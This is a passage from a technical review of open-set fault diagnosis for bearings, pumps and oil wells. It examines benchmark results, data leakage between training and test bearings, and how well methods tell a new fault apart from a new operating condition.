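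The Paderborn University data contain more variety. *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* (Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues, 2016) describes recordings from 32 bearings of one type. Six were healthy, and 12 had artificial damage from sparks, a drill or an engraving tool. The other 14 came from accelerated life tests with heavy loads and thin oil, which damaged 18 of 108 bearings. Most of this damage was pitting from metal fatigue, and nearly all the rest was dents from debris. Each bearing has twenty 4-second recordings of vibration and motor current at each of four combinations of speed, torque and radial force.

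Lessmeier and colleagues also tested whether artificial damage can stand in for real damage. They trained classifiers on healthy and artificially damaged bearings, then tested them on bearings from the life tests. The best accuracy from vibration signals was 75%. That classifier recognised all the inner-ring faults but only 45% of the outer-ring faults, misclassifying the rest as inner-ring faults. When the training data came from real damage on other bearings, the best accuracy was 98.3%. A monitor trained to recognise outer-ring faults from drilled holes might therefore misclassify a naturally worn outer ring, or reject it as unknown.

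### Four held-out faults at one load

Song and colleagues used nine states from the CWRU data, all at a load of 2 horsepower. Every test used the same known classes: healthy, ball faults of 7 and 21 mils, an inner-ring fault of 14 mils and an outer-ring fault of 14 mils. Each of the four tests added one unknown fault. The table gives the AUROC for each test, assuming that the published columns follow the order of the tests (their labels do not match the text). The last column is the average share of unknown windows detected when 5% of known windows are rejected.

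| Method | Outer ring, 7 mils | Ball, 14 mils | Inner ring, 21 mils | Outer ring, 21 mils | Average AUROC | Average detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.9996 | 99.7% |
| Hopfield score with contrastive training | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.944 | 0.9816 | 92.4% |
| Hopfield score alone | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.9725 | 89.7% |
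| Maximum softmax | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.988 | 0.913 | 0.9499 | 78.9% |
| ODIN | 0.797 | 0.465 | 0.765 | 0.438 | 0.6162 | 18.1% |

The second row is Song and colleagues' own method. Their published averages, an AUROC of 0.9943 and a detection rate of 98.6%, leave out the fourth test, where the method did worst. The published standard deviations match all four tests, so the omission looks like a calculation error. It still affects their conclusion that the method is comparable to the Mahalanobis distance, because in the fourth test their method detected 74% of the unknown windows and the Mahalanobis distance detected all of them.

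They also tried a fixed threshold, set to reject 5% of the known training windows as unknown. The classifier never confused two known classes, and it missed only four unknown windows in the first three tests combined. Most of its errors were false rejections.

These figures rest on little data. Judging by the published rates, each test used 755 known windows and about 95 unknown ones. At 0.042 seconds per window, the unknown windows behind each column of the table cover at most four seconds of vibration from one damaged bearing, or about 116 turns of the shaft.

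### Prototypes and reciprocal points on bearings

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Open-Set Recognition Methods for Rolling Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, tested a prototype network on three datasets. They extended it with features at several scales, an attention mechanism and a clustering step that decides which windows to reject. Besides the CWRU and Paderborn data, they used XJTU-SY, a set of bearings that researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University ran to failure. Their main measure, normalised accuracy, is the mean of the accuracy on known windows and the share of unknown windows detected. A method that accepts everything therefore scores about 50%. Averaged over the tasks on each dataset, the results were:

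| Method | CWRU, 18 tasks | XJTU-SY, 6 tasks | Paderborn, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5% | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Prototype network without the additions | 78.0% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 83.7% | 81.5% | 68.6% |
| OpenMax | 78.9% | 81.1% | 74.6% |

On the CWRU data, the plain prototype network did worse than an ordinary network. Its lowest score, 51.5%, came when the 14- and 21-mil outer-ring faults were unknown and the 7-mil fault was known. Xu, Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to the prototype loss, so compact classes are a risk in machine data too.

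The XJTU-SY results show that damage to two different parts can look alike. With cage damage as the unknown and outer-ring damage among the known classes, the full method reached only 75.5%. Even if it made no errors on the known classes, it must have missed about half of the cage windows. When cage and outer-ring damage were both known and the unknown was a bearing with damage to both rings, it scored 100%. Each class came from one bearing, so the network may have reacted to something about that bearing other than the damage. This could explain why the combined fault was not harder to detect, even though it includes familiar outer-ring damage.

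The Paderborn tasks also used one bearing per class (healthy, outer-ring damage and inner-ring damage), all under one operating condition. The full method scored between 88% and 94%. Three of the six tasks treated "healthy" as an unknown class, but plants have more healthy data than any other kind, so only the other three tasks resemble the problem a maintenance team faces.

*Application of adversarial reciprocal point learning in open set fault diagnosis* (2025) applies reciprocal points to bearings as well, and targets new faults that appear unexpectedly under complex operating conditions. Given Vaze and colleagues' results on images, the relevant comparison is with the maximum logit of an equally well-trained classifier.

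### Whether a larger defect is a new fault

Every unknown fault in Song and colleagues' tests is in a part that also has a known fault class. The clearest example is the 14-mil ball fault, since the 7-mil and 21-mil ball faults are both known. If one ball defect grew from 7 to 14 to 21 mils, the correct labels would be a known fault, then "unknown", then a different known fault. Likewise, the known classes in all 18 CWRU tasks of Xu, Wang and colleagues include damage to all three parts, so the unknown faults are new only in size.

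For a maintenance crew, "ball fault" is usually a good answer at any of these sizes, since the repair is to replace the bearing. If the answer were "unknown", the crew would have to investigate a fault they already understand. In one task, Xu, Wang and colleagues found that an unknown 7-mil ball fault was nearly indistinguishable from the known 21-mil one. This is a failure by their measure, but the crew would have received the right diagnosis. A plant may want to know a defect's size to decide how soon to act, but a severity estimate would serve that purpose better than a separate class for each size.

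Some evidence suggests that a fault type stays recognisable as the damage grows. The University of Ottawa recorded 20 bearings, each in a healthy, a slightly damaged and a severely damaged state. In one experiment, Vieira and colleagues trained networks only on the healthy and slightly damaged states, then tested them on other bearings in all three states. The AUROC for identifying the fault type was between 0.87 and 0.90. They did not report results for the severe faults separately, so these may have been harder to identify than the average implies.

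As a fault grows, the kind of signal it produces can also change. Lessmeier and colleagues explain that a small pit produces shock pulses as the balls run over it, whereas extended damage produces broadband vibration that is often hard to tell from noise. They set the boundary between the two at a damage length of one ball diameter, which is 6.75 mm in their bearings. A fault that has grown past this length might reasonably count as new to a classifier trained only on regular pulses. The CWRU pits in these tests measure 0.18 to 0.53 mm, far too small to produce this change.

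Faults in different parts can also have similar features. In a two-dimensional plot of Song and colleagues' features without contrastive training, the unknown 21-mil outer-ring fault overlapped with the known 14-mil inner-ring fault. These two faults need different labels by any standard, so detecting the difference is useful. But the CWRU data can't show whether a network has detected a change of part, size or bearing, because the bearing changes whenever the part or size does.

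### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

No two bearings vibrate in the same way, even with the same kind of damage. If all the training windows for "inner-ring fault" come from one bearing, a network can learn that bearing's peculiarities instead of the signs of the fault. It will do well on further windows from the same bearing but may fail on another bearing. Vieira and colleagues call testing on the same bearing a form of data leakage, because the test contains information that would not be available in practice.

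Leakage is strong when training and test windows come from the same recording, and stronger when the windows overlap. Xu, Wang and colleagues cut 1,000 windows of 1,024 readings from each CWRU class. A 10-second recording at 12,000 readings per second has 120,000 readings, so neighbouring windows must share about 88% of their content. They used 70% of the windows for training and the rest for testing. If they split the windows at random, about 91% of the test windows from known classes had an immediate neighbour in the training set.

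Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020) warned in *Deep Learning Algorithms for Rotating Machinery Intelligent Diagnosis* that random splitting is dangerous when windows overlap. They also found that basic networks were already so accurate on the CWRU data that it was unsuitable for comparing methods. Yet of the 18 bearing diagnosis papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split the data at random and nine split it by load or another condition, which leaves the same bearings in both the training and test data. The remaining paper did not explain its split. All 18 reported results above 94%, and five reported 100%.

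Rosa and colleagues report two studies that measured how much scores on the CWRU data fall when leakage is reduced. Hendriks and colleagues got 95% accuracy over seven classes when training and test data differed in load, but 53% when they differed in pit size and therefore came from different damaged bearings. Abburi and colleagues found that a simple probabilistic classifier's score fell from 85.8% to 69.5%. Both studies still used the same healthy bearings for training and testing, so some leakage remained.

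These comparisons changed the training data as well as the test data, and a network that has seen fewer bearings may simply be worse. Vieira and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training each network once and changing only the test windows. The table shows the AUROC for identifying the fault types, with the range over three ways of presenting the signal to the network:

| Test windows | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa |
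|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings not in the training data | 0.63–0.64 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Training bearings, at another load, speed or severity | 1.00 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |

The same network can thus look perfect or barely better than chance, depending on the test windows. On the Paderborn data, testing on a different recording of the same bearing under the same conditions inflated the score as much as testing on a later part of the same recording.

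The CWRU column needs some caution because each of those networks trained on only three recordings, one per fault type, and the unseen bearings also had pits of a different size. The drop from 1.00 to 0.64 therefore reflects both a new bearing and a new fault severity. Vieira and colleagues also examined the features that mattered most to one of these networks. Recordings of the same bearing at different loads produced nearly identical feature values, while other bearings with the same type of fault often produced different ones.

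The leakage-free results improved with more training bearings and proper tuning. The best average AUROC was 0.93 on the Ottawa data and 0.80 on the Paderborn data. On the CWRU data it was 0.85, from a random forest (a set of decision trees) using hand-designed features, while the best neural network reached 0.75. Results varied widely with the choice of test bearings. On the Paderborn data, the standard deviation over 100 splits was 0.13, so a study with a single split could easily have reported 0.67 or 0.93.

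Lessmeier and colleagues reported 98.3% for real damage using separate bearings for training and testing, and a few later studies also got strong results this way. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results, but they used a different network and different features, so a well-chosen set of features may generalise better than their results suggest.

### The effect of leakage on rejection

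All these measurements concern closed-set classification. In an open-set test, leakage can make known test windows look too much like the training data and unknown ones look different just because they come from a new bearing. Shared runs can have the same effects in a simulation.

Song and colleagues do not describe how they divided the known windows, but they used CWRU data from one load and one sensor position, which include only one recording per state. The training and test windows for each known state must therefore come from the same recording, while the unknown fault always comes from another recording of another bearing. A score that only recognised the five training recordings would reach an AUROC of 1.

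A simulation by Vieira and colleagues gives a sense of scale. They created artificial bearings with three features that respond to a fault, with a value of 1.5 when it is present, and one feature unique to each bearing, with a value of 8. Suppose that a rejection score measures the distance from the average window of a known faulty bearing, and that the network keeps all these features. Ignoring noise:

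- Another window from the same bearing is at a distance of 0.
- A new bearing with the same fault is at √(8² + 8²) = 11.3, because one identity feature disappears and another appears.
- A new bearing without that fault is at √(8² + 8² + 3 × 1.5²) = 11.6.

A test with leakage contains only the first and third cases, and a threshold of 5 separates them perfectly. In a plant, the same threshold would also reject the second case, a known fault on a replacement bearing. If engineers raised the threshold above 11.3 to accept it, random noise would make the last two cases very hard to tell apart, and a new fault would often pass as a known one.

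Leakage may also explain part of the ranking in Song and colleagues' tests. Windows from one short recording vary little, so their covariance is small, and a window from any other recording can lie many standard deviations away. This would particularly favour the Mahalanobis distance. Its advantage might shrink with several bearings per class, because the known windows would be more spread out. The poor results are harder to attribute to leakage. At a 5% false rejection rate, maximum softmax missed about half of the windows in the fourth test, although the unknown fault differed from the known classes in bearing, recording and damage. These differences made the test easy, so a low score on it is stronger evidence against a method than a high score is in its favour.

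A fair test needs known faults on bearings the network has not seen. The seizure benchmark made a related check with familiar and unfamiliar patients. The Paderborn data would allow such a check with bearings, because they include six healthy bearings, six with real inner-ring damage and five with real outer-ring damage. Researchers could train on four healthy bearings and four with inner-ring damage, use the remaining two of each for test windows from the known classes, and treat all five outer-ring bearings as unknown.

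The Ottawa data would permit an even stricter check, because every bearing was also recorded before it was damaged. Five of the 20 bearings later developed cage faults, which could serve as the unknown class. Healthy recordings of the same five bearings, also kept out of training, would serve as known test windows. If a method rejected the healthy recordings as often as the damaged ones, it would be responding to the unfamiliar bearing rather than to the fault. Cage faults would also make the test difficult, because even with labelled examples in training, the best network identified them with an AUROC of only 0.81, compared with more than 0.96 for each of the other three fault types.

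## Telling a new fault from a new operating condition

A replacement bearing or an ordinary change of speed can look like a new fault. Suppose all of a pump's training data come from 1,500 revolutions per minute, where the healthy pump vibrates at about 2.0 mm/s. At 1,800 revolutions per minute the healthy pump vibrates at 2.9 mm/s, but cavitation at the original speed also produces 2.9 mm/s. A rule that rejects everything far from the training data would trigger a needless inspection whenever production speeds up. A network trained to treat 2.0 and 2.9 mm/s as equivalent would avoid this false alarm but miss the cavitation.

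Real windows contain much more than one number, so a network might find features that respond to faults but not to changes in speed. In *Contrastive Learning for Fault Detection and Diagnostics*, Rombach, Michau and Fink (2021) looked for such features in the CWRU bearing data by training a network with the triplet loss, a form of supervised contrastive learning. When they left one of the four motor loads out of training, a classifier using these features was still 100% accurate at that load. In a second experiment, they left out all ball faults and used a clustering algorithm to mark windows that fitted no cluster as outliers. It caught 11% of the 7-mil ball faults, 76% of the 14-mil ones and 43% of the 21-mil ones, and wrongly marked about 2% of the known windows. It assigned many of the remaining ball faults to the cluster of another fault.

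The features therefore worked well under a new load but were poor at revealing new faults. The tests were also easier than the problem a plant would face. No test window combined a new load with a new fault. The clustering algorithm counted windows as neighbours up to a distance of 0.2 in the new-load test and 0.08 in the new-fault test, so no single distance limit had to work for both. The new load also lay between two loads in the training data, which came from the same bearings, and the motor's speed varies by less than 4% over the whole load range.

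### What the training data contain

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Deep-learning-based open set fault diagnosis by extreme value theory*, divide open-set diagnosis into two tasks. In shared-domain diagnosis, the operating conditions are the same in training and in use. In cross-domain diagnosis they differ. (A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, here usually an operating condition.) Later work splits cross-domain diagnosis according to whether anyone has unlabelled recordings from the new condition:

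| Task | Training data for the pump |
|---|---|
| Shared-domain open-set diagnosis | Labelled windows from every speed at which the pump will run |
| Open-set domain adaptation | Labelled windows at 1,500 rpm, and unlabelled ones at 1,800 rpm that may include cavitation |
| Open-set domain generalisation | Labelled windows at one or more other speeds, and nothing from 1,800 rpm |

Li and colleagues' multimode tests belong in the first row, because every mode appeared in training. It isn't always clear from a paper whether the test conditions were also in the training data. According to *Towards a Resilience-Oriented Framework for Fault Diagnosis Under Varying Operating Conditions*, three test protocols go by the name "variable operating conditions". The most common one pools data from all conditions and holds out part of it for testing. A good score on such a test is little evidence of how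 well a method will work at a speed at which the pump has never run.

### Aligning two operating conditions

Most domain adaptation methods for machines try to make features from the two conditions indistinguishable. The adversarial version trains three networks together:

1. A feature extractor F converts labelled windows from the old speed and unlabelled windows from the new speed into features.
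2. A classifier G learns the known classes from the labelled windows.
3. A discriminator D learns to tell from the features which speed a window came from.
4. F learns to help G and to make D fail.

In one formula, with L_cls for the classifier's loss, L_d for the discriminator's loss and λ for a weight, the training solves

min over F and G, max over D: L_cls − λL_d

If D cannot predict the speed from the features better than chance, the features contain no information about the speed, and the class boundaries learned at 1,500 rpm should also work at 1,800 rpm.

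Perfect alignment, however, hides unknown faults. D is reduced to guessing only if old and new windows have the same distribution in feature space, so new windows can't occupy a region that has no old ones. Because the old windows include no cavitation, perfect alignment puts every cavitation window in a region occupied by healthy operation, bearing faults or misalignment, where no score computed from the features can identify it as unknown.

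Alignment also misplaces windows from known classes when the class proportions change. If half of the old windows are healthy but 95% of the new ones are, perfect alignment puts at least 45% of the new windows in fault regions even though they are healthy.

The usual remedy gives each new window a weight w(x) between 0 and 1 that reflects its similarity to the known classes. If D outputs the probability that a window came from the old speed, its loss becomes

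L_d = −E_old[log D(F(x))] − E_new[w(x) log(1 − D(F(x)))]

where E is an average over the windows from that speed. Take 100 new windows, 20 of them cavitation. Without weights, cavitation makes up 20% of the new data that F has to align. With weights of 0.9 for known classes and 0.1 for cavitation, its share drops to about 3%. But if cavitation resembles a bearing fault and gets a weight of 0.8, its share is still 18%. A real bearing fault that sounds very different at the new speed may get a low weight, stay unaligned and end up rejected. The weights need a rough answer to the very question they are meant to help settle.

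Yu and colleagues take their weights from an additional domain classifier. In their setting, the new recordings can lack some known classes and contain new ones, and the method gives low weights to classes that the two conditions don't share. An extreme-value model then rejects the unknown windows. They report better results than competing methods on two bearing datasets. *Coupling deep models and extreme value theory*, also from Xi'an Jiaotong University, fits the rejection model to features from the old condition. That model describes how far the features of known faults vary at the old speed, so it will treat any feature misalignment that remains at the new speed as a sign of an unknown fault.

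Lei, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A fault diagnosis method for rolling bearings in open-set domain adaptation*, combine similarity weights with an autoencoder. The method's average F1 scores on three bearing datasets were 96.60%, 96.56% and 96.62%. Adaptation methods usually label the same recordings they have just trained on, as Lou and colleagues did with the ship data. Such scores therefore don't measure performance in the first minutes after the pump speeds up, when there are no recordings at the new speed to train on.

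### Conditions that nobody recorded

Without data from the new condition, a method has to guess from the old ones which features will stay constant. Researchers usually score such methods with the H-score, the harmonic mean of two rates:

H = 2 × A_known × A_unknown / (A_known + A_unknown)

The H-score is the harmonic mean of A_known, the share of known windows that the method classifies correctly, and A_unknown, the share of unknown windows that it rejects. A method that accepts every window as known scores 0. Rates of 95% and 40% give an H-score of 56%, while their ordinary average is 67.5%. Methods that make different errors can still have the same H-score. A score of 80% could mean 80% on both, 100% on known windows and 67% on unknown ones, or the reverse, and these cases would differ in practice for a maintenance team.

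*Invariant Feature Learning and Open-Space Feature Synthesis* (2025) gives the example of a gearbox whose training data contain only bearing faults, but whose gears may also fail in use. Its method learns features that stay the same across conditions, both within each class and for the known classes as a whole. It also synthesizes features in the open space around the known classes, which tightens the class boundaries. In two case studies, its H-score was 3.2% and 10.0% higher than those of competing methods. Either gain could come from fewer false rejections, fewer missed unknowns, or both.

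Zhu, Long and Yuan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization*, build some signal physics into the network. The filters in its first layer are wavelets, short oscillations of the form

w(t) = C exp(−t²/2s²) cos(2πξt)

Each filter responds to a band around its frequency ξ, which the network can adjust during training, and an attention layer then gives more weight to informative bands. A graph links each window to its ten nearest neighbours and blends their features. Every known class c has a centre μ_c and a spread σ_c, and the method rejects a window if either of two rules applies:

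- The distance to the nearest centre is more than 0.3 times the distance to the second nearest.
- The distance to the nearest centre is more than 3σ_c.

A pump window 4 units from the bearing-fault centre and 10 from the healthy centre has a ratio of 0.4, so the first rule rejects it. At 2 and 10 units the ratio is 0.2, and only the second rule could reject it, if σ_c were below 0.67. The second rule's limit of 3σ_c is loose because the loss term that sets the spread, ‖z − μ_c‖²/σ_c² + log σ_c, is smallest when σ_c is about 1.4 times the typical distance of the class's windows from the centre. That would put the limit more than four times as far out as a typical window, although another loss term pulls σ_c down somewhat. If a new speed moves the features of a known fault, both rules treat it like a new fault, so telling the two apart depends on the features not changing with speed.

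On the Paderborn data the known classes were healthy, inner-ring damage and outer-ring damage, and the unknown was combined damage. The speed was 1,500 rpm in testing, and in training too except where the table says otherwise:

| Change from training to test | H-score, Zhu and colleagues | H-score, best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Radial force 400 to 1,000 N | 79.7% | 65.1% |
| Radial force 1,000 to 400 N | 88.2% | 87.3% |
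| Torque 0.1 to 0.7 Nm | 96.9% | 88.1% |
| Torque 0.7 to 0.1 Nm | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Torque 0.7 to 0.1 Nm, force 400 to 1,000 N | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Torque 0.1 to 0.7 Nm, force 1,000 to 400 N | 92.2% | 88.5% |
| Speed 900 to 1,500 rpm, force 1,000 to 400 N | 87.4% | 85.8% |
| Speed 900 to 1,500 rpm, torque 0.7 to 0.1 Nm | 98.8% | 98.3% |

Changing more settings did not always make the test harder. Raising the force alone gave the worst result, but raising the force and lowering the torque together gave 97.9%. More surprisingly, speed had little effect. In two pairs of tests that differed only in the speed of the training data, training at 900 instead of 1,500 rpm lowered the result by 0.9 points in one pair and 0.1 in the other. The wavelet filters can't explain this, because speed also had little effect on the strongest competing method.

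A possible explanation is data leakage, in which the networks partly recognise individual bearings. Every Paderborn bearing appears in all four operating conditions, and Zhu and colleagues do not describe splitting the data by bearing. Leakage would also help explain the high scores on combined faults, which should be easy to miss.

The ratio of 0.3 came from comparing several values on three of these same eight tests, including their unknown faults. The H-score fell sharply above 0.4, so plant engineers who had to choose the ratio without examples of unknown faults could get much worse results. H-scores on the CWRU data ranged from 94.6% to 98.5%, but the "new conditions" in that data differ by less than 4% in speed.

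### Detecting a fault without naming it

*Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detects faults without identifying their type. A network learns from healthy data to predict one type of sensor signal from the others, for example vibration from current and voltage. A higher load changes all the signals together, so the relation between them may stay the same even if each signal looks unfamiliar. A fault should disturb that relation and increase the prediction error, which therefore serves as a rejection score.

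The hardest test used an electric motor with one broken rotor bar. Training covered only healthy operation at no load and at 25% load. The table gives the AUROC at each load:

| Load | Prediction from other sensors | All sensors joined at the input | Best single sensor type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 50% (new) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 75% (new) | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
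| 100% (new) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

At full load, the single-sensor network usually rated the healthy motor as more anomalous than the one with the broken bar. Prediction from other sensors did better, but its 0.61 is not far above chance. Even training on all five loads raised the figure only to 0.73, so the broken bar is hard to detect at full load in any case.

The scores also changed with the operating condition. On a brushless motor, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 1.00 at each single speed, but 0.68 over all speeds together. For example, if healthy and faulty windows score 1 and 2 at one speed, and 3 and 4 at another, the AUROC is 1 at each speed but 0.75 over both, because the healthy window at the second speed scores higher than the faulty window at the first. The monitor therefore needs a record of the speed to separate healthy windows from faulty ones by score.

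Jensen and colleagues keep a separate running mean and standard deviation of healthy scores for each condition, and raise an alarm when a score is too many standard deviations above the mean. Only low scores update these statistics, so that a fault's high scores don't raise the threshold. With this threshold, the monitor detected 95% of the faulty windows from the brushless motor, and 86% of its alarms were correct. They chose the threshold settings by F1 score, which requires faulty examples to compute.

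The method assumes that someone records the operating condition, that it takes one of a few fixed values, and that the machine is healthy just after each change of condition. For a new condition, the statistics start from healthy data at other conditions. Suppose the scores in that data average 1.0 and only scores below 1.3 can update the statistics. A healthy pump that scores 1.5 at a new speed then sets off alarms indefinitely, because its scores are too high to update the statistics.

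### What recorded conditions and physics add

Signals alone can't always distinguish a new fault from a new operating condition. If a healthy pump at an unrecorded speed and a new fault at the old speed produce the same windows, any rule that uses only those windows has to treat them alike. A record of the speed separates the two, even when the signal is a single vibration value. The force from an unbalanced rotor grows with the square of the speed, so if the pump's vibration follows the same law, a healthy level of 2.0 mm/s at 1,500 rpm becomes 2.9 mm/s at 1,800 rpm. A reading of 2.9 mm/s is therefore expected at 1,800 rpm but 45% too high at 1,500 rpm.

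Speed also shifts frequencies. A bearing defect that causes four impacts per revolution produces 100 per second at 1,500 rpm and 120 at 1,800 rpm. Engineers who record the speed can resample the signal at equal steps of shaft angle, so that the defect shows up as four impacts per revolution at both speeds. But the casing's resonances stay at fixed frequencies in hertz, so their positions in the resampled signal's spectrum vary with speed.

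Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*, compared how changes in speed and load affect fault diagnosis in a gearbox. They trained on two steady conditions and tested on a run that switched between them. When the speed varied between 2,000 and 1,500 rpm, a standard network identified a broken tooth with 80% accuracy. Retraining only its final classifier as a simpler model raised this to 95%. When the torque varied by the same proportion, both versions reached 100%. They explain that load mainly changes the amplitude of vibration, while speed changes its frequencies. All the faults were known, but the result suggests that a plant with limited recording time should cover its range of speeds first.

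Recorded conditions can also guide the training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, replace the discriminator's choice between two conditions with a prediction of the recorded condition c, as a mean μ and a variance σ²:

L_d = ½ log σ² + (c − μ)²/(2σ²)

The penalty for mistaking 1,800 rpm for 1,750 is then smaller than for mistaking it for 1,500. λ increases gradually from zero because faults and operating conditions are physically coupled, and enforcing invariance strictly can distort the features that reveal a fault.

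The pump is an example of this coupling. The inlet pressure it needs to avoid cavitation rises roughly with the square of its speed, so running it 20% faster raises the required pressure by about 44%, which can itself cause cavitation. A network that adapts to all the data it receives at the new speed would learn cavitation as normal. A physical model could compare the actual inlet pressure with the required one, but that needs a pressure sensor, which this pump doesn't have.

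The network of Liu and colleagues keeps training after deployment, using windows that it classifies confidently and that are consistent with the most recent ones. This suits a machine that stays in one state for long periods. However, they tested it only on known faults. An unknown fault that persists and resembles a known one could pass both checks, and the network would then learn the wrong diagnosis.

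Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Working-Condition-Indexed Generative Domain Generalization for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Under Unseen Conditions*, generate artificial training data for a planned operating condition from its settings. In open-set recognition, generated examples of known bearing faults at 1,800 rpm could provide a reference for a rejection rule at that speed, and so reduce false rejections. The generated data could equally widen the known classes until they include a fault that is actually unknown.

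*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) makes the clearest use of recorded conditions. It separates control variables, such as the air and water fed into a plant, from measurements of how the plant responds. An autoencoder trained on healthy data reconstructs the measurements, and a small second network corrects the reconstruction for the current condition. Because the second network takes only the control variables as input, it can't adapt to a fault that shows up only in the measurements.

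Tests on two multiphase flow facilities support this caution. For a gradual air leak, a detector without adaptation had an F1 score of 0.62. Adapting it to every batch of incoming data lowered the score to 0.36, probably because the detector learned part of the fault as normal. Sun and Fink's method scored 0.76. For diverted flow, their method raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.78.

For a blocked air line, however, the method separated faulty from healthy data no better than before. AUROC stayed at 0.61, and F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.70 only because of where the threshold fell. One of the control variables is the input air flow, which is measured in this facility. A blockage may reduce that flow, and the method would then treat the fault as a new operating condition. Using the flow setpoint as the control variable would avoid this error.

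Even a setpoint can hide a fault when the setpoint is adjusted by a controller. If a partly blocked impeller reduces the flow, the controller may speed the pump up to compensate. The higher speed increases vibration, but a monitor that corrects for speed treats the increase as normal and reports that the pump is healthy.

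## Evidence from equipment in service

A machine in service has controllers that compensate for faults, operators who intervene, and sensors that drift or fail. Simulators and laboratory rigs leave most of this out, so signals from working machines are the most relevant evidence. Identifying the studies that use such signals can take some care, because an abstract may read as if the data came from a working machine when they came from a computer model.

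### Reactor pumps and test loops

Kim and colleagues took their signals from a physics-based simulation and a laboratory testbed for journal bearings, in which the shaft turns on a film of oil. None came from a pump in a power plant, although their abstract describes the signals as coming from the monitoring system of reactor coolant pumps, which circulate water through a nuclear plant's core. They explain later in the paper that fault signals from pumps in the field are hard to collect.

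In the simulation, the network trained on 800 windows from four known classes: healthy operation, unbalance, mild preload and heavy preload (a steady sideways force on the shaft). The 2,000 test windows also included three unknown faults. On the testbed, the network trained on 450 windows of healthy operation, unbalance and misalignment, and the 800 test windows also included rubbing, the only unknown fault.

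The reconstruction method, CSSR, was 99.0% accurate on the testbed across known and unknown windows combined. The softmax baseline's results suggest how many rubbing windows CSSR caught. On the testbed's validation data, the baseline scored exactly 75.0% in all five training runs. A method would get this score if there were 200 windows in each of four classes and it classified every known window correctly but accepted every rubbing window as known. If the test set has the same proportions, 99.0% means an average of eight errors per 800 windows, so CSSR caught at least 96% of the rubbing windows. The softmax threshold caught about 20%, assuming it made no errors on the known classes.

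This is a strong result for one rig. The training and test sets have no windows in common, but windows from the same recording could be in both, a form of the leakage that Vieira and colleagues measured on bearings. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover conditions in an actual nuclear plant, and plan to validate the method on real data from pumps coasting to a stop.

Test loops more closely resemble equipment in service because they have the pipes, valves and fluids of an industrial process. The Three-Phase Flow Facility at Cranfield University, for example, sends water, oil and air through a pressurised system. According to *TARD* (2025), the researchers there introduced faults gradually where they could, removed each one at a preset severity and then returned the system to normal. They know when every fault began and ended, which operators of working equipment rarely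 do. But they also chose every fault, so the data contain no unexpected ones.

### The 3W oil-well data

The main public example of service data comes from offshore oil wells. Petrobras, Brazil's state-owned oil company, released the first version of its 3W dataset in 2019. Each instance in the dataset is a recording that is either normal throughout or contains one type of undesirable event. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *3W dataset* (2019) lists 1,984 instances with eight variables each. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which has 2,228 instances and 27 variables, including pressures, temperatures, flow rates and valve positions.

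The instances are real, simulated or hand-drawn. The real ones come from 42 wells and date from mid-2011 to mid-2023. Some events are rare in practice, so the simulated instances come from OLGA, a commercial flow simulator. For rare events that are also hard to simulate, Petrobras experts drew a curve for each variable on paper, and software turned the scans into time series.

| Event | Real | Simulated | Hand-drawn |
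|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 594 | 0 | 0 |
| Abrupt rise in water and sediment | 4 | 114 | 10 |
| Unprompted closure of the downhole safety valve | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| Severe slugging (strong periodic surges in flow) | 32 | 74 | 0 |
| Flow instability (irregular disturbances) | 343 | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid loss of productivity | 11 | 439 | 0 |
| Quick restriction of the production choke valve | 6 | 215 | 0 |
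| Mineral scale in the production choke valve | 36 | 0 | 10 |
| Hydrate (ice-like crystals) in the production line | 14 | 81 | 0 |
| Hydrate in the service line | 57 | 150 | 0 |

Excluding normal operation and flow instability, only 182 real instances remain. The rarest event has four, too few for a reliable test, because a method with a true detection rate of only 47% would still reject all four as unknown one time in 20. By the same standard, rejecting all 57 service-line hydrate instances would rule out any rate below about 95%. Both calculations assume that the events are independent, so several events from one well would provide weaker evidence.

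Petrobras deliberately kept the flaws in the real data. *Unlocking Data-driven Solutions for Oil Wells Monitoring*, a post by the dataset's creators, lists missing values, miscalibrated sensors, frozen sensors and outliers, and argues that any method for real monitoring systems must cope with them. Across the whole dataset, 66% of the variables are missing from their instances and 10% are frozen at one value. The 66% overstates how much data is missing from the real wells, because nearly half of the missing variables are in simulated and hand-drawn instances from version 1, which have no values for the 20 variables that Petrobras added later.

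A flaw such as a frozen pressure sensor produces a pattern that may match no known class, so a rejection score could flag it as a new fault. The flag might be useful to the operator, but the problem is in the sensor rather than the well.

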